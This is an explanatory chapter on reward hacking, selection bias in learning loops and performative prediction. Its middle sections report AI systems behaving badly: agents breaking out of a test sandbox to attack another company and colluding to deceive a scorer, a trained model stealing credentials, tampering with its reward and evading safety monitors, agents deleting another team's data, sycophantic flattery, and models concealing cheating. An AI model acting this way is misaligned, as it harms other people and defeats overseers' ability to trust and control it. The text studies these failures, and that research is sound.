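Suppose an attempt has an 80% chance of a reward of −1 and a 20% chance of +1. Its average reward is −0.6, while a broken call gets the example discarded, which counts as 0. An attempt that succeeds with probability s has an average reward of 2s − 1, so a broken call has the higher average reward whenever s is below one half.

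Training can make broken calls more likely even though it never learns from them because, as with the message router, making failed attempts less likely makes the alternative more likely. If b is the probability of a broken call, η is the step size and there is no baseline, the log-odds of a broken call keep rising, on average by 0.6ηb(1 − b) per rollout. GRPO's group baseline would cancel this effect, but it needs several answers to the same request, and a live request normally gets only one.

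Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. If a broken call also earns −1, the average change becomes (0.6 − 1)ηb(1 − b), which is negative, so broken calls disappear.

The other, subtler failure arose because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose that part of the reward by replying without an edit. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalized asking too many, and the share of replies with edits dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward until the share was stable.

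### Outcomes that go missing

The broken tool calls are an extreme example of a common problem. Many systems learn only from cases with a recorded outcome, and those cases are rarely a random sample.

Suppose a model forecasts whether companies will announce a merger by a deadline, and 30% of them do. News sites report 90% of the mergers promptly, but the system manages to confirm only half of the cases where nothing happened. Of every 100 questions, it then keeps 27 with the answer "yes" and 35 with the answer "no". A forecaster trained on these settles at 27/62, or 44%, instead of 30%. If q is the true probability, and r₁ and r₀ are the chances of recording a "yes" and a "no", the loop learns

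q·r₁ / (q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₀)

This equals q only if r₁ = r₀. A calibration check on the recorded cases wouldn't reveal the error, because 44% of those events did happen. Discarding unresolved questions, as FutureWorld did with more than a third of them, is therefore harmless only if "yes" and "no" outcomes are equally likely to go missing.

Reweighting can correct the bias if the designers know the recording rates. Giving each "yes" a weight of 1/0.9 and each "no" a weight of 1/0.5 brings the estimate back to 30%. Reweighting can't help with outcomes that are never recorded. For example, a bank that lends only to people its model rates highly doesn't find out whether the others would have repaid.

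When an agent's output determines which cases are dropped from training, the agent can learn to produce output that gets them dropped. For example, if an event has a probability of 0.6, forecasting 0.6 loses 0.24 on average under the Brier score. If the training program discards forecasts it can't read, an unreadable forecast loses nothing, so even an ideal forecaster scores better by writing gibberish. A penalty above 0.25 for unreadable forecasts removes this incentive, because the expected loss of an honest forecast is never more than 0.25.

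### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in a live product than in a simulation, but also harder to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas in a live product, they say, users trying to get work done complain, and each complaint serves as a bug report. If the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

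Most of the argument depends on that condition. In the case of the broken tool calls, users presumably did see tasks fail, but the loop discarded the examples that would have shown it. Cursor's staff discovered the surplus of questions through monitoring, not user complaints. Users also complain only about faults they notice and dislike.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and users liked the new version even though it was bad for some of them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One change in the update was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

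OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To see how this could happen, suppose an agreeable answer scores 0.1 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.2 higher on user ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the frank answer scores 0.04 higher overall. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the agreeable answer scores 0.02 higher. Even a lead this small will keep training the model toward agreeable answers for as long as it lasts.

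Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the test and trial results and finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and started to restore the previous version on Monday.

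This is OpenAI's early account of its own mistake, and the update combined several changes, so nobody can say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The company also thinks ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases. In its first statement, quoted by Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Cursor's argument is strongest where a fault shows up quickly and bothers users, as when code doesn't run. It is much weaker for personal advice, because users enjoy flattery immediately, while the harm may come months later and they may never connect it to the advice. Code can also have faults that go unnoticed, such as a security hole that sits in a program for years without bothering anyone.

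### What else a model learns from cheating

Hard-coding the answer to a test does limited damage, but rewarding a model for cheating may also teach it a general habit of pursuing reward by any means. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

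The following month, researchers at Anthropic published an experiment on how such behaviour might arise. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, took a model of the size of Anthropic's Opus and trained it on 80 of the company's own production environments that they knew to be hackable. The model learned to hack them. In simulations it then did much worse things, including:

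- stealing credentials and attacking other organisations' computers to get hold of an answer key,
- tampering with its own reward,
- giving advice on building biological weapons because a grader seemed to want it,
- trying repeatedly to get round safety monitoring in order to cheat on a task.

Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised cyberattack in the same simulations. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of hackable rewards from that of a lot of additional reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues call their conclusion tentative and describe reward hacking in training as a plausible risk factor behind the recent incidents. The trained model behaved well when there was no obvious grader, and they found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

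Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for the same tendency in a less contrived setting. They took several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference between the two copies' code shows how far the model follows the grader when the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagree.

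This difference tended to grow during training, while the differences for other authorities stayed small. The difference also extended to honesty. A late checkpoint was much more likely than an early one to decide whether to keep a promise based on what it had learned about the grader. For an open model that other researchers had trained to reward-hack, the difference for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

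### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives agents 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and reports the average share of runs in which they cheat. Faisal's report has more of the ranking:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
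| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The broad definition of cheating covers both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to get the job done. For example, one agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The margins of error are also wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The order of neighbouring models therefore means little, but the gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

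The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got less reassuring results on cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models and that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat 14.1% of the time. AISI had set up one test wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. The model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert.

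AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and infers that the details of training matter a great deal. Gray Swan's figures also suggest this, since Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Neither set of tests shows which details matter.

### Which remedies help

The most direct remedy is to find the exploit and repair the reward. Detection doesn't have to be perfect. In the example at the start of this section, hard-coding earns 1 and honest work averages 0.7. If a monitor catches a fraction c of the hard-coded programs and gives them 0, hard-coding averages 1 − c, so honest work earns more on average once c is above 30%. If the caught programs get −1 instead, the threshold falls to 15%.

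Training will also favour any exploit that the monitor misses. For some of its later model's training tasks, Cursor deleted a feature from a working program and rewarded the model for rebuilding it. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model found a leftover cache file and worked out part of the deleted code from it. On another task, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor's monitoring tools caught both exploits, but the company could not have listed such tricks in advance. Asking the model whether it cheated cannot replace monitoring. In AISI's tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

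Rejecting a cheat may also not be enough if other agents can read about it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that shared a record of their teammates' work. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record had any entries. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A system that learns from shared notes should probably delete rejected cheats instead of storing them as warnings.

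A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move towards an exploit. In the hard-coding example, a penalty of strength 0.1 measured from the original model would hold hard-coding at 17%, and a penalty of 0.3 would hold it at about 3%. But the penalty would limit a useful new method with the same reward advantage just as much. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early, and gave no better result than training without it at any given distance from the starting policy, although they warn that this could depend on their settings.

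Early stopping works if the true reward rises before it falls and someone can tell when it has peaked. The proxy score keeps rising after that peak, but a team can detect the decline by checking a sample by hand. To see the drop from 69% to 58% in the first round of the example, they would have to check about 150 programs from before the round and 150 from after it. In that example, however, the true success rate falls from the first update, so it would be best not to train on the proxy at all.

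Collecting fresh judgements as the policy changes should help more. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model k times during training would add βd log k to the final true reward, if α and β stayed the same each time. They did not test this prediction. With the made-up values from earlier and four rounds, the reward at d = 7.4 would rise from 1.5 to 3.5. Cursor's loop does something similar every five hours, since its data comes from users reacting to the latest version. Fresh judgements correct a proxy that has drifted away from what people prefer, but if people prefer flattery, fresh judgements will still favour it.

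Independent tests are the main safeguard against that, provided they measure the right thing. OpenAI had many tests in April 2025, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. It has since added tests that do. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from ordinary alignment tests that anything was wrong with their model. Anthropic admits in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Its new tests include a hacking task that a model can complete only by breaking the rules. Even this may not catch a model that has learned to do whatever it thinks the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model can look just like a well-behaved one while a grader is watching.

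## Does learning settle when the predictions change the outcomes?

The rain forecaster can't change the weather, but many forecasts affect what they predict. If a bank predicts that a borrower will probably default and charges a higher interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. If a navigation app predicts a clear road, drivers take that road and fill it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such forecasts performative, and they developed a theory of learning from them in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

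Learning can still settle if people respond weakly to the forecasts or the updates are cautious. But it may not settle on the best-scoring forecasts, and even accurate forecasts can do harm.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two properties, which coincide when forecasts have no effect:

- A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining it on those data changes nothing.
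- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss after deployment, when each alternative is judged on the data that the alternative itself would produce.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Suppose a video platform predicts how many minutes people will watch a video, and shows videos with high predictions more prominently. The average watch time is then a + bθ, where θ is the prediction, b is the strength of its influence and a is the part that doesn't depend on it. Under squared loss the best fit is the average outcome, so each retraining sets

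θ ← a + bθ

The prediction stops changing at a/(1 − b), and each round multiplies its distance from that point by b. If a = 5 and b = 0.5, the stable prediction is 10 minutes. A prediction that starts at 2 moves to 6, 8, 9 and 9.5.

Now suppose an app predicts the delay on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the prediction is high. If a = 25 and b = −1.5, the stable prediction is again 10 minutes. But a prediction of 12 keeps so many drivers away that the delay falls to 7. The app then predicts 7, drivers return, and the delay rises to 14.5. The next delays are 3.25 and about 20.1, each 1.5 times as far from 10 as the one before.

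Smaller steps would fix this. If the app uses the rain forecaster's rule and removes only a fraction α of the error, each update multiplies the distance from 10 by 1 − α(1 − b). With α = 0.2, each update halves the distance, and any α below 0.8 makes it shrink toward zero.

The swings also shrink, by about 13% a round, if the app retrains on the last two rounds together. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it includes data from earlier rounds. The loop is also easier to stabilise if some people ignore the forecast. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the multiplier is proportional to the share of people who respond, so if 40% of drivers ignored the app, the multiplier would be −0.9 and the predictions would settle.

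The app could even calculate the stable prediction directly, without waiting for retraining to reach it. Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that three successive predictions are enough to calculate b. For the road, the predictions 12, 7 and 14.5 give b = (14.5 − 7)/(7 − 12) = −1.5, so a = 25 and the stable prediction is 10. The app needs enough data to average out the noise, and a and b must stay the same across the three predictions.

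### When influence is stronger than the signal

Small steps can't help when b is above 1. With a = 5 and b = 1.5, a predicted watch time of 2 minutes becomes 8, then 17, then 30.5, and smaller updates only slow the climb. Hardt's remedy is to add a penalty δθ² to the loss, so that each retraining sets

θ ← (a + bθ)/(1 + δ)

This converges when the size of b is below 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the prediction settles at 10 minutes.

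At that prediction, however, people watch for 5 + 1.5 × 10 = 20 minutes on average, so the loop has settled on a forecast of half the true value. Hardt argues that the settled predictions still recover the direction of what he calls the stable signal, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, such as a video's quality. The prediction for a video with a = 10 settles at 20 minutes, so the better video ranks higher.

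The ranking is reliable only if the influence is equally strong for every video. A video with a = 6 and b = 1 settles at 6, below the worse video's 10. Hardt also analyses unequal influence, and his formulas allow this kind of reversal.

He applies the same idea to language models that train partly on text written by earlier versions. In a simplified version of that loop, where the model is a single number, if 90% of the data come from the previous model and 10% from real text, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, apart from sampling noise. With no real text, the starting error never shrinks.

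### The general condition

Most models have many parameters, and they can change people's characteristics as well as the outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

εβ/γ < 1

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. The distance is the least average shift needed to turn one set of data into the other.
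- β is the smoothness of the loss, or how fast its gradient can change as the data or parameters change.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss (in this formula it isn't a discount factor). If the loss curves sharply, a small shift in the data can't move the best model far.

Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. For the loss (y − θ)², both β and γ are 2, and in the examples above ε is the absolute value of b, so the ratio is below 1 when b lies between −1 and 1. Convergence is slow when the ratio is close to 1. At 0.99, it can take about 460 rounds to remove 99% of the initial distance.

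The curvature of the loss matters even when predictions have only a tiny influence on outcomes. Suppose θ must lie between −1 and 1, the loss is yθ, which has no curvature in θ, and deploying θ makes y equal to 0.01θ. Any positive y makes −1 the best θ, and any negative y makes 1 the best, so retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever unless it starts at exactly zero.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender using real credit data on 18,357 people, but they invented the applicants' responses. Applicants could alter three of their ten characteristics, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Retraining settled within a few rounds when these changes were hard to make, and diverged when they were easy.

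### A loop with nowhere to settle

Suppose an app forecasts the chance that a road will jam. If the forecast is below one half, everybody takes the road and it jams. Otherwise it stays clear. After a forecast of 0 the road jams, so the retrained app forecasts 1. The road then stays clear, so the next forecast is 0. The forecasts keep alternating between 0 and 1 forever, and each is as wrong as possible.

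No stable forecast exists in this example, which Perdomo and colleagues give in abstract form, because any forecast below 0.5 produces a jam and any forecast of 0.5 or higher prevents one. The performatively optimal forecast is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25.

Real decisions often depend on such thresholds. Suppose a school gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 70%, and the help raises one group's chance from 60% to 85%. The first model predicts 60%, so the students get help and 85% graduate. A model retrained on that result predicts 85%, so the school withdraws the help and the rate drops back to 60%.

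### Choosing among models at random

A forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing at random among several models. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved that a stable mixture of models can always be reached, however people respond to the predictions.

Their proof uses regret, which is a learner's total loss minus the loss the best single model would have had on the same data. For a no-regret learner, the average regret per round shrinks to zero, even if an opponent picks each round's data after seeing the current model. Gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps has this property when the loss is convex.

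Suppose the learner deploys a new model in each of T rounds, keeps them all, and from then on draws one at random for each prediction. On the data this mixture produces, no single model would have an average loss lower than the mixture's by more than the regret divided by T. This result requires no assumption about how people respond, because the regret guarantee covers the worst possible response. Random variation in the data averages out. For convex losses, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

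Retraining on the latest round alone is not a no-regret method, as the alternating forecasts show. Fitting all past outcomes is one for squared loss. On the jamming road, it produces the forecasts

0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, …

These forecasts approach one half, and the road jams about half the time. A random choice among them has an average loss close to 0.25, and no fixed forecast could do better on the same outcomes. Choosing at random between 0 and 1 would not be stable, because both forecasts always turn out wrong, for a loss of 1, while a constant forecast of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25 on the same data.

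The mixture is stable only in the sense that the forecaster can't improve by switching to one fixed forecast. The road still always jams after a forecast of 3/7 and never after a forecast of 1/2, so a driver who knew the pattern could predict every jam.

Finding a single stable model can be much harder. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, the problem is as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, for which no efficient algorithm is known. This holds even for squared loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters. The difficulty comes from having many parameters that affect one another; the road example had only one, so one line of algebra solved it.

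Random mixtures avoid that problem, but learning one can require deploying a great many models. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduced the number to roughly d × log(1/tolerance), where d is the number of parameters. With ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, that is about 70 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. A method whose error shrinks as 1/√T after T deployments would need about a million. They also proved that, for high accuracy, no method can do much better in the worst case.

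If εβ/γ is at most 1, the average of the models in the mixture is a stable model, so the forecaster doesn't need to randomise. None of these results apply directly to large neural networks, which have billions of parameters and non-convex losses.

### A better score for a worse forecast

Suppose a newspaper forecasts shortages, and readers stock up when the forecast is high. A forecast p makes the probability of a shortage 0.2 + 0.5p. Retraining settles at p = 0.4, where the forecast is accurate and the expected Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. For any other forecast, the expected score is

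p² − 2p(0.2 + 0.5p) + (0.2 + 0.5p) = 0.2 + 0.1p

A forecast of 0 therefore gets the best score, averaging 0.20. That forecast is wrong, since shortages still happen 20% of the time. The Brier score is proper only when the forecast has no effect on the outcome. Here, forecasting 0 adds 0.04 to the score through inaccuracy, but it also makes shortages rarer and so easier to predict, which lowers the score by 0.08.

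In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed that for every strictly proper score, there is a situation with exactly one accurate forecast in which another forecast scores better. They also proved that if people's responses to a forecast are drawn from a smooth random distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it lies at the edge of the range of possible forecasts.

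The error is limited when the influence is weak. With the Brier score and two possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast can miss the true probability by at most half the slope of the response, which is 0.25 in the shortage example. For two outcomes, a score can be designed to make the error as small as desired, but it must weight accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. For three or more outcomes, no proper score can do this. In 948 simulations with five outcomes and random linear responses, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

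### Which training methods reward influence

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the incentive disappears if the outcome's probability is held fixed while the forecast is chosen. For the methods in earlier sections, this means two training programs can use the same Brier score and settle on different forecasts.

| Set-up | Does it credit influence? | Shortage forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Move the forecast towards the observed outcome | No | 0.4 |
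| Publish one forecast and score all rollouts on the resulting outcome | No | 0.4 |
| Publish every rollout to a separate audience and score it on that audience's outcome | Yes | 0 |
| Release several versions and keep the one with the best live score | Yes | 0 |

If two rollouts forecast 0.3 and 0.5 and the newspaper has published 0.4, the chance of a shortage is 0.4 and both rollouts have an expected score of 0.25, so on average the update favours neither. If each forecast instead goes to a separate town, the expected score is 0.23 for the forecast of 0.3 and 0.25 for the forecast of 0.5. The policy-gradient rule then favours 0.3, later 0.2, and eventually 0.

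This incentive is weak compared with the noise. The difference between those two forecasts would take about 360 pairs of towns to reach two standard errors. A small trial would probably fail to detect it, but a product with millions of users provides enough data to learn it.

AlphaBet and FutureWorld score all the rollouts on a question against the same outcome, so their training doesn't reward a forecast for changing events. Cursor's live training does reward influence, because it scores each answer by the reaction of the user who received it. Adding up rewards over time can also reward influence, even when each event's own score does not. If today's forecast affects next week's events, and next week's scores count towards today's reward, training favours forecasts that make next week's events easier to predict.

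### Policies that change their environment

In reinforcement learning, a deployed policy can change both the rewards and the transitions (the probabilities of moving from one state to another). Recommendations can change how users behave, and self-driving cars can change how pedestrians behave. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy stable if it is the best policy for the environment it creates.

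A stable policy can be worse than an unstable one. In a version of their example, a policy picks action A with probability θ and otherwise picks B. The reward is 0.5 − 0.2θ for A and 0.5 + 0.2θ for B. Always picking B is stable and gives an average reward of 0.5 per step. Picking A a quarter of the time gives 0.525, because sometimes using A raises B's reward. But B's reward is then 0.55 and A's is only 0.45, so retraining drops A and the average falls back to 0.5.

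Retraining can also fail to improve on the starting policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulation in which the reward for an action is the probability that the policy picks it. When the policy picks among four actions at random, each action earns 0.25, so retraining on those rewards gives no improvement. A policy that always picked the same action in each state would earn 1. In the simulation, retraining never changed the starting policy, while a method designed to seek the performative optimum improved steadily.

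Mandal and colleagues proved that retraining converges if a penalty on how often the policy visits each state and takes each action has a strength λ above

12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴

S is the number of states, ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and transitions, and γ is the discount factor. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ has to be about 2 million. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed 10, so with a penalty that strong, rewards would barely affect the policy. Weaker penalties may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover them. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) extends the result to environments that adapt over several rounds, under a comparable condition.

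Random mixtures help less in reinforcement learning than in prediction. Mandal (2026) proved in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can always reach a locally stable mixture, which no small change to the policy would improve. Global stability, where no other policy would do better in the same environments, is sometimes impossible.

His counterexample is a chain of stages with two actions at each. Suppose there are ten stages, and one action is always safe while the other ends the episode 20% of the time. The environment chooses the safe action to make the deployed policy do as badly as possible. A mixture that leans very slightly towards action 1 half the time and towards action 2 the other half gets through all ten stages about 35% of the time. Changing to action 1 at a single stage doesn't help, because action 1 is safe in half of the environments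 and dangerous in the other half. But a policy that took action 1 at every stage would always get through in half of the environments and get through 11% of the time in the rest, for an average of 55%. Mandal proved that every mixture in this chain can be improved in this way.

If the transitions stay close to a fixed reference, a learner can get close to global stability, however the rewards respond to the policy. The remaining gap is at most of the order of γε_P/(1 − γ)³, where ε_P is the limit on how far the transitions can be from the reference. For ε_P = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, this expression is 0.04 out of a possible total reward of 2. For γ = 0.9, it is 9 out of 10, so the bound guarantees very little.

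### Stable, accurate and harmful

Suppose that a group of borrowers would default 10% of the time at ordinary interest rates, and that when a bank forecasts a default probability of p, it charges higher rates that raise the true probability to 0.1 + 0.6p. With retraining, the forecast settles at 25%. That forecast is perfectly calibrated, and new data will keep confirming it, but 15 of every 25 defaults happen only because of the forecast. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would not reveal this. The bank would have to offer some borrowers ordinary rates to find out.

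When predictions change outcomes, learning can settle on more than one forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose forecast of a bank run affects whether customers withdraw their money. In their example, a published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate. Retraining from any forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and from any forecast above 60% to 90%. The expected Brier score is 0.09 at both, so it doesn't distinguish a bank that is probably safe from one that is probably about to fail.

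A forecaster that gets credit for its influence on the outcome would do even more damage. On the same curve, the newspaper would get its best expected score, 0.054, by forecasting a run with 100% certainty, which would make a run 94.6% likely.

### Evidence from schools

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System is one of the best-documented real cases. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it ran from 2012 to 2023 and scored students in grades 6 to 9 using more than 40 characteristics. The state did not tell schools how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what the schools did.

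Farina and Perdomo say the Wisconsin data show a jump in graduation at the score that separates flagged from unflagged students. Such a jump would make the system performative, with a threshold like the one in the school example above. But it is hard to say what caused the jump without records of the help students received.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system using nearly a decade of data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. In the published version (2025), they question how much individual predictions add where inequality largely determines the outcomes, even if the predictions are accurate and effective help exists. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that data on whole schools or districts predict dropout just as reliably. Retraining a model in such a setting might settle easily, because individual scores affect the outcomes so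 little, but still not help the students.

A system that changes outcomes can also look better in its own data than it is. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses models that learn from people who have already reacted to their predictions, such as an app's existing users. In the worst case, the predictions come true only for those people. Rodemann and colleagues derive limits on this error, illustrate them with real data on assigning people to job training, and find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.
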